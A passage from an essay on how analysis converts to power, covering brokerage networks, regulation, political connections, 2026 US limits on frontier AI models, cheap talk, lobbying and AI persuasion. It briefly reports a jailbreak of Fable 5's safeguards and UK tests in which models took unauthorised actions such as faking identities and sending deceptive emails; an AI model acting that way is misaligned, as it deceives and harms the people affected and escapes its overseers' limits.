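In Britain, where the rules on selective disclosure did not change, analysts' school-tie advantage remained large throughout. A worldwide event, such as the end of the dot-com boom, should have affected both countries. An American legal settlement in 2003 might still have contributed by making ten large brokerage firms separate their research from their investment banking, but it is not obvious why this would have hurt analysts with school ties so much more than other analysts.

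The American analysts lost their advantage even though their classmates and ability hadn't changed. Something similar happened to hedge funds connected to lobbyists after the STOCK Act. Neither rule stopped people from finding jobs or clients through old friends, so these ties can still bring opportunities and trust even when they no longer provide secret information.

### The Medici

In 1434, the banker Cosimo de' Medici took control of Florence, and his family dominated the city for three centuries. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, used historians' records to map nine kinds of relationship among the city's leading families, including marriages, business partnerships and loans. They trace the family's rise to a failed class revolt and the cost of later wars, which transformed relations within the elite. But they argue that the Medici gained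 control because they alone linked parts of the elite that were otherwise separate.

A simple example shows why such a position brings power. If ten families all deal with one another, they have 45 relationships, and any two can plan something without the rest. If each deals only with the Medici, there are ten relationships, and every plan involving two families has to go through the Medici, who can delay or refuse it without giving anyone an order.

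Cosimo rarely seemed to give orders. He served only three two-month terms in Florence's highest office and hardly ever made a public speech. When people begged him to act, he usually said little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that". Padgett and Ansell call his style robust action, meaning behaviour that others can interpret in several ways and that leaves his options open. People who needed his help had to guess what he wanted and try to provide it.

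Padgett and Ansell argue that Cosimo's party formed around him as the elite changed, without his planning it, and that he suddenly recognised its political use during a war with Milan. If they are right, analysis helped him use the network but did not create it.

Cosimo's intentions are hard to establish because he hid them. Padgett and Ansell quote the biographer Vespasiano, who wrote that whenever Cosimo wanted something, he made it appear that somebody else had started it. A man who did this habitually could plan his rise carefully and leave evidence suggesting it was unplanned. He also had a bank with branches across Europe, so his position in the network was not his only source of power. Historians study the Medici because they succeeded, and nobody knows how many other European families held similar positions and gained little from them.

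### Networks for machines

A machine would have some advantages as a broker. Burt's executives discussed their work with about a dozen people on average, whereas a machine could hold detailed conversations with thousands at once. It would largely escape Aral and Van Alstyne's trade-off, because talking to an additional distant contact would not leave it less time for the others. It could also bring in some ideas without talking to anyone. A model trained on writing from many industries can suggest to a shipping company a scheduling method that airlines already use.

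But a broker gains control only while others cannot make the same connection. If several suppliers' models can pass on the airlines' method or introduce landowners to developers, no supplier can charge much for the service.

A machine can also gain trust through a record of accuracy. Where results arrive quickly, as in short-term forecasting, it could make more checkable predictions in a month than a person makes in a career. Every copy of the model could share that record, whereas a human adviser's record helps only the adviser and perhaps her firm. The record becomes less useful when the supplier releases a new version, since the new model may make different mistakes. It is also weak evidence about other kinds of work. A board could not judge from a thousand good forecasts of monthly sales whether to trust the model's advice on a merger.

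Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Suppose two companies preparing bids for the same business both consult one model. If the model uses what one company says to advise the other, both will stop confiding in it once they find out. If it keeps the conversations separate, it has no more information about either bid than a separate adviser would. Human brokers face the same problem, but each serves fewer clients, and those clients know that an indiscretion could end the broker's career.

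Many opportunities also depend on favours. A banker who introduces a client to an investor expects help in return one day, and people who never return favours stop receiving them. A machine that works for a bank can return favours with the bank's loans and introductions, but one acting alone has little to offer until it controls something others want.

A lender relies on a company's audited accounts partly because a careless auditor can be sued and lose the right to practise. A model has no licence or savings to lose. Its supplier could promise to pay for its mistakes, but the lender would then be relying on the supplier's money and reputation.

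Favours and liability are therefore much bigger obstacles for a model acting alone than for a firm that uses one. A bank can combine the model's analysis with its own clients, licence and reputation. This fits Patel's view that power depends on authority and trust, because people would be cooperating with the bank, whatever produced its advice.

### Following advice and taking credit

Experiments with doctors suggest that professionals do not always follow accurate AI advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues asked 50 American doctors to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have dismissed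 answers they disagreed with or not known how to question the model well.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that giving radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent of that judgement, although both were based on the same X-rays.

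Doctors who only partly trust a model's advice lose more of its benefit than traders do. A fund with doubts can buy fewer contracts, but a doctor usually has to choose one treatment. If a model's advice reduces her confidence in a diagnosis from 80% to 60%, she may still give the same treatment. These experiments used much weaker models than today's, and doctors with years of experience of good AI advice may follow it more readily.

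Professionals also have a reason to hide the advice they do follow. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with about 4,400 people. Participants judged workers who used AI to be lazier and less competent than workers who got other kinds of help. People expected these judgements and were less willing to tell managers and colleagues that they used AI.

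A consultant who gets a good recommendation from a model may present it as her own. If the recommendation works, the client trusts her more and calls her again, but the model gains no reputation with the client. She can switch to another supplier's model the following week and keep the client.

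## Relations with regulators and governments

Consultants can switch from one supplier's model to another only while the government lets them use both. On 12 June 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. Consultants who relied on either model had to find another, however skilfully they had used it.

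Routine government approvals and contracts often determine who profits from analysis. A drug company may correctly conclude from its trials that a drug works, but it can't sell the drug until a regulator agrees. If the drug would bring in $50 million a month, an unnecessary ten-month delay loses the company $500 million in sales. An excellent judge of flood risk can't sell insurance without a licence. A regulator with few inspectors has to choose which firms to investigate, so two firms that break the same rule may fare very differently.

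The state is also a customer. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, recounts how the Defense Department turned against Anthropic when the company tried to negotiate a contract for classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract with the department the next day. The administration has since fought in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

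### Who gains from regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. An industry can ask the state for money, fixed prices, limits on new competitors or help against rival products. Butter producers, for example, want the state to suppress margarine and encourage people to eat bread. Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major airline to start since Congress created the board in 1938. Someone who had worked out how to run an airline more cheaply could use the idea only by buying or joining an existing airline.

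Stigler argued that industries win fights over regulation because each firm has much more at stake than each customer. For example, if a rule adds $10 a year to the fares of each of 10 million travellers, five airlines might each gain $20 million a year. Few travellers would spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $10, but an airline would pay several people to defend it full-time.

The main objection to Stigler's theory is that many rules hurt the industries they govern. Factories have to pay for filters on their chimneys, and in 1978 Congress opened American aviation to new competitors although most of the large airlines opposed it. Stigler accepted that some rules are a burden, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. He considered them exceptions and thought his theory explained them too, since some industries have less political strength than others. But if an industry's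 strength is judged by whether a rule helps or hurts it, no rule could count against the theory. Testing the theory requires a measure of strength taken in advance. Stigler offered one for trucking, where he found that in the early 1930s American states with more trucks on their farms tended to allow heavier trucks.

Sam Peltzman revised the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, officials want support from customers as well as producers, so they let prices rise only until a further increase would lose them more support from customers than it would gain from the industry. On this view, an industry rarely gets everything it wants and sometimes loses.

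A rule can also hurt an industry while helping its largest firms, because they can spread the cost of complying over more sales, as large AI suppliers do with the cost of training. Suppose every company must pay $5 million a year for a safety audit. If a small company closes because of this, a larger one may gain more from taking on its customers than the audit costs.

### What a connection is worth

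Economists estimate the value of a political connection by looking at share prices when news suddenly makes the connection more or less useful. This method, called an event study, compares what a share did with what it would normally have done that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its usual return when the market doesn't move. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. A president falls ill, and the market drops 2%, so the share should drop 2.4%. If it drops 6.4%, its abnormal return is −4%, a loss of $20 million for a company worth $500 million. If the news made the president 10 percentage points more likely to lose power, investors apparently expected his loss of power to cost the company about $200 million.

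In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Raymond Fisman estimated how much of Indonesian companies' value came from their ties to Suharto, the country's long-serving president. Rumours about Suharto's health unsettled the Jakarta stock market six times between 1995 and 1997. Fisman compared 79 companies that a consulting firm had rated from 1 to 5 for their dependence on Suharto. The more dependent companies lost more of their value, and the gap was wider when the whole market fell further. Investment bankers guessed that the market would fall by 20% if Suharto died suddenly. Using that figure, Fisman calculated that connections accounted for roughly a quarter of the value of the best-connected companies.

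Suharto's medical check-up did not make these companies' managers less able, so their skill does not explain the losses. But investors may have feared that a new president would punish Suharto's friends, which is different from fearing that they would lose the favours he gave them.

The best-known American case is Timothy Geithner, whose nomination as treasury secretary became public in November 2008, during the financial crisis. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) found that financial firms with earlier ties to him had abnormal returns of about 6% after the first full day of trading and about 12% after ten days. Their shares did unusually badly in January, when news about his taxes put his confirmation in doubt. This makes it less likely that the earlier gains were a coincidence.

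Investors could have had reasons for this other than expecting favours. Geithner had been running the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so the firms he knew were mostly those whose failure would have done the most damage. Suppose a bank will be worth $100 if it survives the crisis and nothing if it doesn't, and investors put its chance of survival at 80%. If they expect a competent treasury secretary to raise that chance to 85%, the bank's value rises from $80 to $85, or about 6%. A small bank that was already safe would gain almost nothing.

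Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for differences between firms, such as size, but they can't rule out every other difference as the explanation. They prefer the explanation that officials in an emergency have wide discretion and little time, so they rely on people they already know and trust. A firm whose executives the secretary calls for advice may benefit even if he doesn't mean to help it and its executives are no better at analysis than the people he doesn't call.

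Fisman and others found in a 2012 study that ties to Dick Cheney, the American vice-president from 2001 to 2009, were worth approximately nothing to companies' shareholders. Ties to Geithner may have been worth more because he was about to decide which banks to rescue. All these studies measure what investors expected, and investors can be wrong about what officials will do.

### Restricted models in 2026

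Looking for flaws in software counts as analysis here, because the code is often public but few people can see what is wrong with it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* quotes the company as saying that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose not to release it to the public. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports that roughly 50 partners had access, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase.

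By early May, the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials were apparently worried that the model might reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The government had no specific legal authority to demand this. Anthropic could have refused, but that might have worsened its already poor relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

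On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The order stated that its section on new models did not authorise mandatory licensing, but the Commerce Department kept its existing powers to restrict exports under other laws.

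Ten days later, the department used those laws on Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed for selected customers. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Under American law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

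Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic wrote in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way to get round the model's safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that other companies' public models could find the same flaws. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about the problem. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

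On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the administration had approved. There were roughly 20, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), and OpenAI had not named any of them.

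| Model | Who could use it | Legal basis for the limit | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 partners | None (Anthropic's choice, then a White House request) | From April |
| Fable 5 | No customers | Export controls | 12 June to 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | No customers | Export controls | 12 to 26 June |
| Mythos 5 | About 100 approved organisations | Export controls, partly relaxed | 26 June to 1 July |
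| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved customers | None (a government request) | 26 June to about 8 July |

The controls ended on 30 June. In return, Cyber Security News (2026) reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The White House called participation voluntary.

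Officials finished the framework in early August and showed it to a few large companies but not to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that the framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticisms.

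### Caution or advantage

The case for caution is that defenders need time. If everybody gets a model that finds software flaws on the same day, attackers can exploit a flaw before the software's maker fixes it and customers install the fix. Giving the maker a month's head start may protect millions of people who never use the model.

Later tests made the danger look more real. Nolan reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 that the institute tested, took two. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off important safeguards, so the result is better evidence of what the models could do than of what customers could make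 them do.

The government cleared Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Fable 5 had more safeguards. Caution can explain this order, because Mythos 5 went to about a hundred known organisations, while Fable 5 would have gone back to the general public.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action that shut down Fable 5. Waters's *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* quotes Bruce Schneier on the earlier Mythos release. Schneier thought the same warning could have come six months sooner or later, and he doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone. If it didn't, a limited release would have made sense even for a harmless model.

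On another reading, restrictions help the firms that get access. Waters points out that a software company without access can't match a rival's promise of a "Mythos-vetted" product. Scarcity might also let AI suppliers raise their prices, which have been falling for years. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership of the trusted-partner programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although companies outside it don't know how to qualify.

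Secrecy gives a further advantage to the companies that have seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that know the threshold can plan their next model around it, while others may waste months preparing for a review they never needed. Smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval.

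Yet the framework also slows the large companies down. If a new model stays ahead of its competitors for four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of that time. The developer's own staff may have only limited access to the model during the review. Open models apparently face no such delay, so their makers could catch up.

The events of June fit Stigler's theory badly. Anthropic lost access to its own best products weeks after filing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI objected to government-approved access becoming "the long-term default". Amazon seems unlikely to have sabotaged Anthropic, since it is Anthropic's main backer in cloud computing and stood to lose from the suspension. The August framework fits the theory better, because a few large companies learned rules that their smaller rivals could not read. But the state had its own interests, including access to the models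 for its security agencies, which Stigler's theory cannot easily explain.

The list of trusted partners would help decide between the two readings. When Microsoft uses a model to fix a flaw in Windows, everyone who runs Windows benefits, including companies that compete with each other. When a bank uses it to fix its own private software, the bank keeps most of the benefit. The list would suggest caution if it were full of software makers, hospitals and water companies, and favours if it were full of the administration's friends. The Center for American Progress imagines the secrecy allowing one political party to get a new model before an election while the other does not, but it has no evidence that this happened.

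Nobody seems to have published evidence that early access changed any company's profits. Researchers could use an event study to test for an effect, but they would need to know which companies got access and when investors found out. Even for the named Mythos Preview partners, the effect would be hard to detect. A $100 million benefit is 0.01% of the value of a $1 trillion company, far less than its shares move on an ordinary day. Investors also learned from April's announcement that software everywhere was less safe than they had thought, which may have moved the same shares in either direction. Smaller security firms would make a better test.

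The periods of exclusive access were also short. If GPT-5.6 is worth $10 million a year to a customer, having it twelve days early is worth about $330,000. Early access could be worth far more to a company that used it to find a serious flaw before an attacker did, but neither the company nor the attacker would have much reason to disclose that.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the US administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they met officials again on 3 December and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. By the end of January, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance with the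 accord.

All six signatories make advanced AI models or the chips that run them. Nvidia's main business is designing chips. If these companies had been included because they analyse AI policy unusually well, we would expect to see other good analysts among the signatories, such as leading forecasters or academic security researchers. Friendship doesn't explain Anthropic's inclusion either, since the administration had spent months in court trying to label it a security risk and the defence secretary had called its chief executive "an ideological lunatic". The government wanted what Anthropic owned, or at least some control over it.

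Better analysis still played a part, because officials would have cared much less about Mythos if it had been bad at finding flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's technology advisers, recalled that Anthropic's chief executive came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". But the company got the meeting even though the model did the analysis, much as a bank keeps the profits its trading model makes. A meeting with Anthropic would have been less urgent if a dozen other companies had been selling equally good models.

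The companies also know things about their models that the government doesn't. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and its staff now informally report to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. Officials have to rely heavily on what the companies tell them. The companies' advantage here is mostly privileged information rather than better analysis, since a good outside analyst with the same internal test results might advise the government equally well.

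Being consulted by the government gives a company political power only if it changes what the government decides. The clearest sign of such influence came before the accord, when the June order was still being drafted. A draft would have given the government 90 days with each new model, and Lawfare reports that the signed version cut this to 30. The CSIS analysis describes the change as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and others sympathetic to the industry's argument that regulation would slow American companies down. The companies may have won the change with good arguments, or officials may have feared losing the race with China, a concern that companies could raise without any special insight.

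The government also influenced AI companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures. A month later, Anthropic faced such a measure. It could explain in detail why it thought the jailbreak was minor, but it still had to switch off both models the same day. By the time the government let it switch them back on, the company had agreed to consult officials about its future releases.

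## From advice and money to political influence

Premise 5 is that wealth or insight changes political decisions. People who have either can advise officials, persuade voters, or spend money on campaigns. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was minor. It probably understood the model better than any official did, but officials had a reason to discount its opinion because it wanted to keep selling the model.

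### Advice from someone with an interest

The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows more than the person she advises but wants a different decision. Suppose a minister must decide how much to spend on flood defences, between nothing and £1 billion, and at first considers every amount in that range equally likely to be right. An engineer at a construction firm knows the right amount exactly, but she would like him to spend £50 million more. He knows this about her and can't check her figure. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the usual formulas for what each of them loses, with all amounts on a scale from 0 to 1:

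minister's loss = (θ − a)²

engineer's loss = (θ + b − a)²

Here θ is the right amount, a is what the minister spends, and b is the engineer's bias, which is 0.05.

If he believed every figure she gave, she would add £50 million to each. Once he learned to subtract £50 million, she would add £100 million, and soon her figures would mean nothing. But he can believe vaguer advice. Suppose she says only that the need is low, medium or high, and he spends £67 million, £300 million or £733 million accordingly. If the right amount is £400 million, she wants him to spend £450 million. Saying "medium" gets her £150 million less than she wants, while "high" gets her £283 million more, so she truthfully says "medium".

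This works only if the ranges behind the words are the right size. At the border between two ranges, the engineer must find both words equally good, which requires each range to be wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total has to equal 1. Since w must be more than zero, the number of distinguishable messages is the largest whole N for which

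2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a b of 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the engineer can choose among three messages at most. They cover the ranges from zero to £133 million, £133 million to £467 million, and £467 million to £1 billion. If b is 0.25 or more, she has only one message, and the minister learns nothing from it because she would send it whatever the truth was.

Perfect analysis therefore does not overcome distrust of the adviser's motives. With three messages, the minister typically misses the right amount by about £126 million (the root-mean-square error), compared with £289 million without advice. An honest engineer whose estimates typically missed by £100 million would be more useful to him than one who is never wrong but wants £50 million extra.

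Skill still matters somewhat if the listener trusts the adviser a little. Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, showed for one class of preferences that the listener's decisions vary more when the adviser is better informed. Her advice moves the listener further from what he would have done alone.

Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, changed a different assumption by making the adviser pay for her research, and in that case she passes on everything she finds. An engineer who expects to say only "low", "medium" or "high" has no reason to pay for a survey accurate to the nearest million, so distrust leads her to do less research. If machines make the research free, she no longer has a reason to limit it, and she again knows more than she can credibly report.

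### Ways round distrust

An adviser can escape the problem if she has evidence that the listener can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's model with earlier ones in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the engineer has a survey that she can show or hide but not forge. If it supports spending £900 million, she will show it. The minister will then assume that an engineer who shows nothing has a lower figure, so one whose survey supports £800 million will show hers too. The same reasoning applies to each lower figure, until only an engineer with the lowest has nothing to gain by showing it. But the minister must know that a survey exists, because otherwise he can't tell whether an engineer who shows nothing is hiding one or never did one.

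An outsider can get a hearing with evidence that others can check. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an AI tool that a member of the public in Estonia built to find mistakes in bills. The tool flagged wording that let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month. Its builder didn't need a reputation, because anyone could compare the finding with the text. Estonia's prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to avoid such errors.

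Reputation helps keep advisers honest when nobody can check their advice immediately, because an adviser who hopes to return next year loses more by exaggerating this year. But Sobel pointed out in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) that an adviser with hostile aims also has a reason to be accurate for a while, so that the listener believes her when the stakes are high. A good record on minor questions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an adviser will be honest on major ones.

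The minister could also consult a rival adviser. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, models two perfectly informed advisers who speak in turn. If both want him to spend too much, he gains nothing by hearing the second. If one wants too much and the other too little, he always does better by hearing both. A taxpayers' group that wants smaller flood defences may therefore help the minister more than a second construction firm, even if both are equally expert. The engineer will not welcome the group, but its presence can make the minister more willing to act on what she knows.

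### What lobbyists sell

Lobbyists are advisers with an obvious interest, but they spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff tried to explain this by arguing that lobbying mostly helps allies do what they already want to do. Suppose a legislator divides 1,000 hours of staff time a month equally among ten causes. A lobbyist who contributes 200 hours of research, drafting and vote-counting to one cause triples the work on it, from 100 hours to 300, without changing the legislator's mind.

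In this account, good analysis matters in politics because an ally can do more with accurate research than with sloppy research. Crawford and Sobel's problem also largely disappears, since the lobbyist and the legislator want nearly the same thing. But the analyst first has to find a legislator who supports the cause, and without one, even a brilliant case would gain no influence through this kind of lobbying.

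Lobbyists' earnings provide some evidence of what clients are buying. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had worked for an American senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in immediately fell by 24% and stayed down. The loss was larger if the senator had been senior or had served on powerful committees.

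A lobbyist knows just as much about tax law after the senator she used to work for leaves office, so if her revenue falls by 24%, clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The remaining 76% doesn't measure the value of her expertise, because she may have had other contacts. Some of the lost revenue may also have been payment for a kind of expertise, such as knowing which arguments that senator found convincing.

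*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, tested connections against expertise more directly. They found that when a politician moved to a committee that dealt with another subject, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to change subject too. A lobbyist who had worked on health might start working on defence, which would be surprising if their main asset were knowledge of health. The study also found a group of experts to whom politicians of both parties listened, so expertise does give some lobbyists access, but connections raised pay more consistently.

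These two studies measure what clients paid for, which may include meetings that don't change any law. Studies of connected firms' share prices have a similar limitation, because they show only what investors expected a connection to be worth.

### Machine-written letters

People who can't afford a lobbyist can still write to the government, and AI has made this much easier. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, quotes a British MP's caseworker who says half the emails her office receives involve AI. The head of an association of council lawyers said that complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and that most are now around ten times longer. At two minutes a page, a lawyer would need almost 67 hours to read 100 of these longer complaints, compared with less than seven hours for 100 of the old length.

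Some of these letters presumably make good points that their senders could not have put into legal language without help. But chatbots sometimes cite another country's law or make material up, and councils get no extra money for checking. The effort of writing a long letter was also evidence that the sender cared about the subject, and officials lose that evidence when a machine can produce a thousand letters in minutes.

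In October 2023, automated responses flooded a British consultation on tobacco and vaping. According to research from the universities of Edinburgh and Bath, described in Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026), officials classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Nearly all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6% of the valid responses supported the restrictions. If nobody had noticed the fraud, support would have appeared to be about 19%.

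The campaign failed, and a ban on single-use vapes took effect in June 2025. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports that the fake responses came from a small cluster of internet addresses and repeated the same wording. These patterns are clear evidence of automation but weaker evidence that AI wrote the responses. Today's models could easily vary the wording, and a local council may have no screening software.

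An American regulator had more trouble in June 2025, when the agency that controls air pollution in part of Southern California received more than 20,000 comments opposing two clean-air rules, sent through an AI-powered platform called CiviClick. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, most of those who replied said they had sent nothing. The agency's board later rejected the rules. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) concludes that the comments seemingly worked. But the gas industry strongly opposed the rules, and one of the state's most powerful lobbying firms ran the campaign against them, so the board might have voted the same way without the fake comments.

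Governments have begun to use AI to read what people send them. Stokel-Walker reports that Consult, a tool the British government built, sorted more than 50,000 responses about water reform into themes in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. Reading the responses by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken over 4,000 hours. But 22 hours is less than two seconds per response, so the experts could have read only a small share of them. If the tool files an unusual and correct objection under a common heading, the minister may never see it.

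Other governments use AI in work closer to drafting laws. Italy's Senate uses it to group similar amendments, and New Zealand's drafting office has tested it on the notes that explain each clause of a bill. It is much harder to find out how often officials ask a model what policy to adopt. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study that looks for AI-written text in government documents, notes that paraphrasing and translation can defeat the detectors. If an official asks a model for five options and describes the best one in her own words, the document contains no AI-written text to detect.

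### Persuading voters

An analyst whom officials ignore can try to persuade the public. Barak and Edelman doubted in 2022 that a machine could gain much by manipulating people. By then, early AI systems had debated professionals but had not matched their skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested much newer models against expert persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI model. The table shows how much each group of persuaders changed agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

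| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

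AI's advantage seems to come from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

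These results are strong evidence that machines can persuade, but they do little to show that better analysis brings power, because a campaign that had reached the wrong conclusions could use the same machine just as well. The advantage would go to whoever could use the machine most, such as a rich campaign with millions of phone numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if both sides have equally persuasive AI, its suppliers might gain power instead, since they decide which positions their models will argue for.

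The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But 21p is a very small sacrifice, and many people are glad to have given to charity, so the donations may not have been against the participants' interests.

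Most of the effect on attitudes also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect from either AI or humans on a new decision about donating.

It is hard to know how many votes such conversations could change. Suppose a candidate is four points behind in an election with 100,000 voters. She must win just over 2,000 voters from the leader. If one voter in ten agrees to a 14-minute chat, and four in ten of those support the leader, she must convert about half of them. In the experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, but the participants were paid volunteers, and someone can change her mind about one policy without changing her vote.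 The leader could also use the same AI to win voters back. A campaign would probably do best by reaching voters in the last few days before the election, so that the effect had less time to fade.

Persuading voters isn't enough to change laws. An elected candidate still has to win over other legislators, and voters who changed their minds before the election may have changed them back by the time the legislature votes.

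### Spending on the 2026 midterms

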